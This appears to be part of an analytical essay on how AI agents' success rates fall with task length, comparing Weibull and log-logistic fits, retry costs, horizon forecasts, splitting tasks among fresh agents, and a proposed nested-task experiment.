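The sharp drops that Hou and colleagues found resemble Zhao's estimates of a within-task shape above 1 for the strongest agents. This is only weak evidence that the hazard rises during METR's tasks, because both results could arise if longer tasks are harder from the beginning. Serval's experiment does observe errors as they happen, but even there the hazard rose mainly because later steps were more demanding. An agent on a long software project may face a similar increase, since each change has to fit with a growing amount of earlier work.

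## What the shape implies for very long tasks

The latest measurements of AI agents' horizons come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. The best agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes these figures from the news site The Information. METR normally reports 50% horizons, so the best agents' 50% horizon is now roughly 40 hours.

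Direct evidence about tasks well beyond an agent's horizon is still scarce. The new suite has much longer tasks than the old one, but most of its human completion times are estimates. Cotra looked at the 19 tasks in the old suite that take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

The longest task in that suite takes 30 hours, or 2.5 times Opus 4.6's horizon. For a task that long, a Weibull curve predicts a success rate of 18% with κ = 1, 27% with κ = 0.7 and 33% with κ = 0.5. A handful of tasks is too few to show which prediction is right. Claims about what the best agents can do at eight or fifty times their horizon therefore depend on the fitted curve.

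### Extrapolating from a 40-hour horizon

The table shows how much the predictions differ for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. The last column gives predictions from a log-logistic curve with the same slope at the horizon as the Weibull curve with κ = 0.7.

| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.37 | Log-logistic, β = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
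| 80 hours | 25% | 32% | 38% | 41% | 34% |
| 160 hours (a month) | 6% | 16% | 25% | 31% | 21% |
| 320 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | about 0 | 0.002% | 0.7% | 5% | 2% |

At eight times the horizon, the predicted success rate ranges from 0.4% to 22% depending on κ. Replacing the Weibull curve with a log-logistic one more than doubles the prediction for a 320-hour task and raises the prediction for a year-long task a thousandfold. This is because the log-logistic falls as a fixed power of task length, while a Weibull with κ below 1 eventually falls faster than any power. Ord once suggested that the Weibull has a power-law tail, which would make very long tasks look more feasible than the curve implies.

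An error in the horizon affects the predicted success rate about as much as an error in κ. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With κ = 0.7, the predicted success rate on a 320-hour task would then range from 0.5% to 19%, almost the same range as in the table.

All of these curves also assume that difficulty keeps growing with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this roughly holds for tasks above 30 minutes, but they recommend checking it again whenever a suite adds longer tasks. Cotra argues that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project usually benefits from division. She suspects that most very long software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, success could fall more slowly beyond a few weeks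 than any curve fitted to shorter tasks predicts.

### Attempts and costs

A low success rate need not rule out using an agent, because the user can run it again. If each run succeeds independently with probability S(t), one success takes 1/S(t) attempts on average. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator, turns this into a cost per success:

cost = hours of human work × cost per hour of that work × 1/S(t)

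By default, it assumes that a person costs $150 an hour and that an agent takes 80 steps per hour of human work, at $0.22 each, or $17.60 per hour. It accompanies a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose author usually adds the cost of a person spending 20% of the task's length checking each attempt. That adds $30 per hour of human work, which is more than the agent's $17.60. The table applies these prices to an agent with a 40-hour horizon on a 320-hour task, which would cost $48,000 if a person did it.

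| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts | 256 | 19.5 | 4.5 |
| Computing | $1.44 million | $110,000 | $25,000 |
| Human checking | $2.46 million | $187,000 | $43,000 |
| Total relative to a person | 81 times | 6.2 times | 1.4 times |

The agent is more expensive in every column. Without human checking, it would be cheaper than a person whenever a success takes fewer than 8.5 attempts, which is true for tasks up to 3.1 times the horizon for κ = 1, 5 times for κ = 0.7 and 21 times for κ = 0.37. With human checking, the limits shrink to 1.7, 2.1 and 3.9 times. So κ affects cost much more when a program can check the result than when a person has to. If a person has to check, a longer horizon is worth more than a lower κ.

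These figures probably understate the number of attempts needed, because repeated runs at the same task tend to have the same outcome. In the earlier example with two kinds of task, easy two-hour tasks take 1.5 attempts per success and hard ones take 55, an average of 28. An estimate based on the overall success rate of 34% would be only about three.

According to the forum post, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and κ = 0.7 has a 16% chance of completing a month-long task, and hence an 83% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If κ is 0.7 only because tasks differ in difficulty, with a constant hazard within each, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 56%. It is lower still if the hazard rises within each task, because the same success curve then requires larger differences between tasks. Running an agent many times is a poor way to finish a particular project unless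 that project suits the agent.

### The forecast for month-long tasks

The author also used the Weibull curve to predict when agents will complete long projects. The forecast starts from a horizon of 5 hours in February 2026, doubles it every seven months and keeps κ at 0.7. On these assumptions, agents would succeed at month-long tasks (160 hours of work) 10% of the time in July 2027, 25% in March 2028 and 50% in January 2029.

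Horizons have grown much faster than that. METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in the same February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon apparently reached 40 hours in November 2026, a year earlier than forecast. Two more doublings would bring it to 160 hours in January 2028 if each takes seven months, or around the end of June 2027 if each takes 3.6 months.

The seven-month figure was already out of date when the forecast appeared. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR released TH1.1, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on compute. The doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown, but going from 12 hours to 40 in nine months implies a slower pace, with a doubling about every five months.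 This comparison doesn't establish whether growth has slowed, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide and the two suites are very different.

Other forecasters were also too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she put the chance of more than about 40 hours at 20%. By March, she expected it to exceed 100 hours on the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite.

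κ, which the author calls "the variable to watch", has no effect on the January 2029 date, because a Weibull curve passes through 50% at the horizon whatever its shape. With a seven-month doubling time, lowering κ from 0.7 to 0.5 brings the date for 25% success forward by four months and the date for 10% by seven. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the gains are about two months and three and a half. The author's summary gives a gain of 7 to 16 months, but the formula gives at most 7 for any of these thresholds.

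The kind of work may matter more than either assumption. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current pace. It may not close that soon, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

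### Is κ fixed by architecture?

The forecast holds κ at 0.7 because its author thinks that scaling cannot change it. The author bases this partly on Hamilton's finding that κ had no relation to capability, and partly on the argument that a model can't learn a job as a person does, because its only memory of a task is its context and its weights don't change while it works. On this view, the human value of 0.37 comes from learning on the job, and κ for AI agents will stay near 0.7 until someone builds models that learn continually.

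That explanation doesn't fit a κ of 0.7. If an agent learned nothing during a task and its context became more cluttered, its hazard would stay constant or rise, and κ would be 1 or more. If a κ of 0.7 describes the course of a single task, the hazard falls by 19% every time the elapsed time doubles. Either an agent with the author's architecture already improves during a task, perhaps by reading the code and keeping notes, or the κ comes from something other than learning.

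A stable κ would also be weak evidence about architecture, because κ depends on the task suite as well as the agent. For example, GPT-5's κ dropped between METR's two releases. And κ may not be stable, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 is only about 0.5.

If differences between tasks keep κ low, ordinary training could raise it by strengthening an agent's weak areas, although the author treats a higher κ as a setback. It is also unclear whether the human κ comes from learning on the job, given how METR collected the human data. κ is therefore not evidence that agents need continual learning to finish very long projects, though they may well need it.

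### Splitting a task among fresh agents

One way around a limited horizon is to divide a long task and give each part to a fresh agent. The forum post's author concludes that this makes matters worse. With a 40-hour horizon and κ = 0.7, the cumulative hazard of a 160-hour task for a single agent is

ln 2 · (160/40)^0.7 = 1.83

which gives a success rate of e^(−1.83), or 16%. A 16-hour part has a cumulative hazard of

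ln 2 · (16/40)^0.7 = 0.365

and a success rate of 69%. Ten parts have a total cumulative hazard of 3.65, so all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time.

This is because each new agent starts at the high end of the hazard curve. In the single run, the hazard averages 2.3% per hour over the first 16 hours and 0.8% over the last 16. Each of the ten agents works only 16 hours, so all of them face the higher average rate.

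For *N* equal parts of a task of length *T*, the total is

ln 2 · N · (T/(N·h))^κ = N^(1−κ) · ln 2 · (T/h)^κ

Splitting therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by N^(1−κ). With ten parts and κ = 0.7, the factor is 10^0.3, or about 2, so splitting lowers the chance of success to roughly its square. Splitting makes no difference if κ is 1, and it helps if κ is above 1.

The calculation assumes that nobody checks the parts until the end. If someone can check each part when it is finished and rerun the ones that failed, a part takes 1.44 attempts on average. The project then takes about 230 hours of work, compared with about 1,000 for an agent that repeats the whole task until it succeeds. At the prices above, including human checking, the project costs about $11,000 with split parts, $47,000 with whole-task repeats, and $24,000 with a person doing the work. Checking each part therefore makes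 splitting the cheapest option even with κ at 0.7, when it would otherwise be a mistake.

The checks don't have to be perfect. If each one misses a tenth of the failures, the finished project is sound 65% of the time. Applying the same checker to repeated runs of the whole task would give almost the same figure but take about three times the work.

This may explain how agents have completed some projects far beyond their measured horizons. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but she judged in March that agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on tasks specified this precisely. An agent writing a compiler can test it on thousands of small programs and fix each fault separately, so it doesn't need one unbroken run of correct work.

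Many projects offer no such test. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation for METR's own research, and METR's staff had to score the results. None was good enough to use. The parts of a project may also depend on one another. Cotra notes that someone building a small game in a day keeps finding that the game logic depends on how the graphics work. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who don't know the whole project to work on the parts might itself take two months.

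### The same split under three explanations of κ

The 2.6% figure is also based on the assumption that κ = 0.7 describes the hazard within each task. If tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, the effect of splitting depends instead on the within-task shape *k*, which can be higher than κ.

The ten parts of one project share its difficulty. If the agent handles the project's programming language well, all ten parts are probably easy. Raising 69% to the tenth power assumes instead that the parts come from ten unrelated projects. In Zhao's frailty model, splitting a project among *N* fresh agents gives the same chance of success as giving one agent a task N^((1−k)/k) times as long as the project. For ten agents and a 160-hour project, the equivalent single task takes 429 hours with k = 0.7, 160 hours with k = 1 and 51 hours with k = 2.

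The table shows the resulting success rates. It also shows what happens if a run is still on course after 80 hours and the user either lets it continue or hands the second half to a fresh agent.

| Hazard within each task | *k* | Ten fresh agents complete the project | Same agent completes the second half | Fresh agent completes the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.7 | 2.6% | 50% | 32% |
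| Constant | 1 | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| Rises | 2 | 44% | 50% | 73% |

In every row, a single agent completes the whole project 16% of the time, and a run that has survived 80 hours has a 50% chance of finishing. If the hazard falls during the task, the agent has become more reliable and the user should keep it. If the hazard is constant, survival only shows that the project is probably easy, which helps a fresh agent just as much. If the hazard rises, the project is probably easy but the agent has become less reliable, so the user should replace it.

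Zhao's estimates from repeated runs favor a *k* above 1 for the strongest agents, which would make the last row the most relevant. But those estimates could reflect either a hazard that rises during a task or long tasks that are harder throughout, and fresh agents can help only in the first case. Whether they do depends on why the hazard rises. If old errors in the context are distracting the agent, a fresh copy starts without them. But if later stages are harder because each change has to fit with more existing code, the fresh copy faces the same difficulty and knows less about the code.

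The same applies to a falling hazard. An agent might become less likely to fail as it learns how a program works, and good notes could pass on some of that knowledge. Or the risk might come from misreading the original instructions, which an agent might avoid if it takes over correct work with a clear description of the next step. The 32% and 2.6% in the first row assume that each fresh agent faces the full initial risk again.

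### An experiment with nested tasks

Zhao proposes testing agents on several opening sections of the same task. A 40-hour project, for example, might have versions that end after 10, 20 and 40 hours of human work, with many runs of each. The table shows the success rates to expect on one project if the agent completes the 10-hour version 80% of the time. Zhao's test could show which row is right.

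| Within-task shape *k* | 10-hour version | 20-hour version | 40-hour version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (falling hazard) | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 2 (rising hazard) | 80% | 41% | 3% |

An analyst would estimate *k* separately for each project and only then average the results, to avoid mixing easy and hard projects again.

Telling *k* = 2 from *k* = 1 on a single project takes about 16 runs each of the 10-hour and 40-hour versions. Telling *k* = 0.7 from *k* = 1 takes about 160 of each, which would cost roughly $140,000 in computing at the calculator's default prices. If researchers assume that *k* is similar across projects, they could spread these runs over 30 of them, so that one unusual project would affect the result less.

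The design has practical difficulties. Every version needs the same instructions, and the agent shouldn't know where it will have to stop, or it may plan the short versions differently. People have to do the same projects and record when they reach each stopping point, because *k* depends on the human times. Unfinished work is also hard to score. A half-built program may fail its tests even though the agent can still finish it correctly, or pass them despite a design mistake that ruins it later. Researchers could save the state of a run at each stopping point and start many continuations from it. If none succeeds but continuations from other runs do, the saved run had probably already failed.

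Saved states would also let researchers compare the original agent directly with a fresh one. Starting from the same correct state at hour 20, they could let the original continue in some runs and give the work to a fresh copy in others. If the original does better, it has learned something that the handover didn't pass on. If the fresh copy does better, the original's history is hurting its performance. Equal results would mean that any change in the hazard comes from the work itself.
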